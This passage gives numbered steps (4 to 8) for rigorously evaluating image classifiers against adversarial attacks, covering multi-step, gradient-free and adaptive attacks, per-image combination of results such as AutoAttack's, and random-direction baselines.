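4. Run a multi-step attack at the same budgets, with at least two loss functions. Give the number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts, and show that more steps and restarts no longer lower the accuracy. The gap between this result and the one-step result shows how much the attacker gains by recomputing the direction.
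5. Add an attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack, and perturbations computed on another network. A second attack that follows the same gradients, such as iterated FGSM after PGD, is a poor substitute.
6. Design an attack for the defence itself. If the defence adds a component to an existing network, attack that network first and reuse the perturbations. If the defence is random, average the gradients over many draws. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and reduced one such defence from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.
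7. Combine the results image by image, counting an image as robust only if every attack failed on it. Taking the best single attack's overall accuracy can overstate robustness. For one CIFAR-10 network, the strongest part of AutoAttack left 29.10%, while all four together left 26.93%.
8. Test random directions of the same length as the attack. For FGSM, changing each value by $\varepsilon$ with a random sign matches both the l-infinity and the l2 length, apart from clipping. If random signs cause nearly as many errors, the network is sensitive to noise in general, and the attack's success says little about its particular direction. Rossolini's test, which mixes the attack direction with noise, can then show how closely a perturbation has to follow that direction to cause an error.
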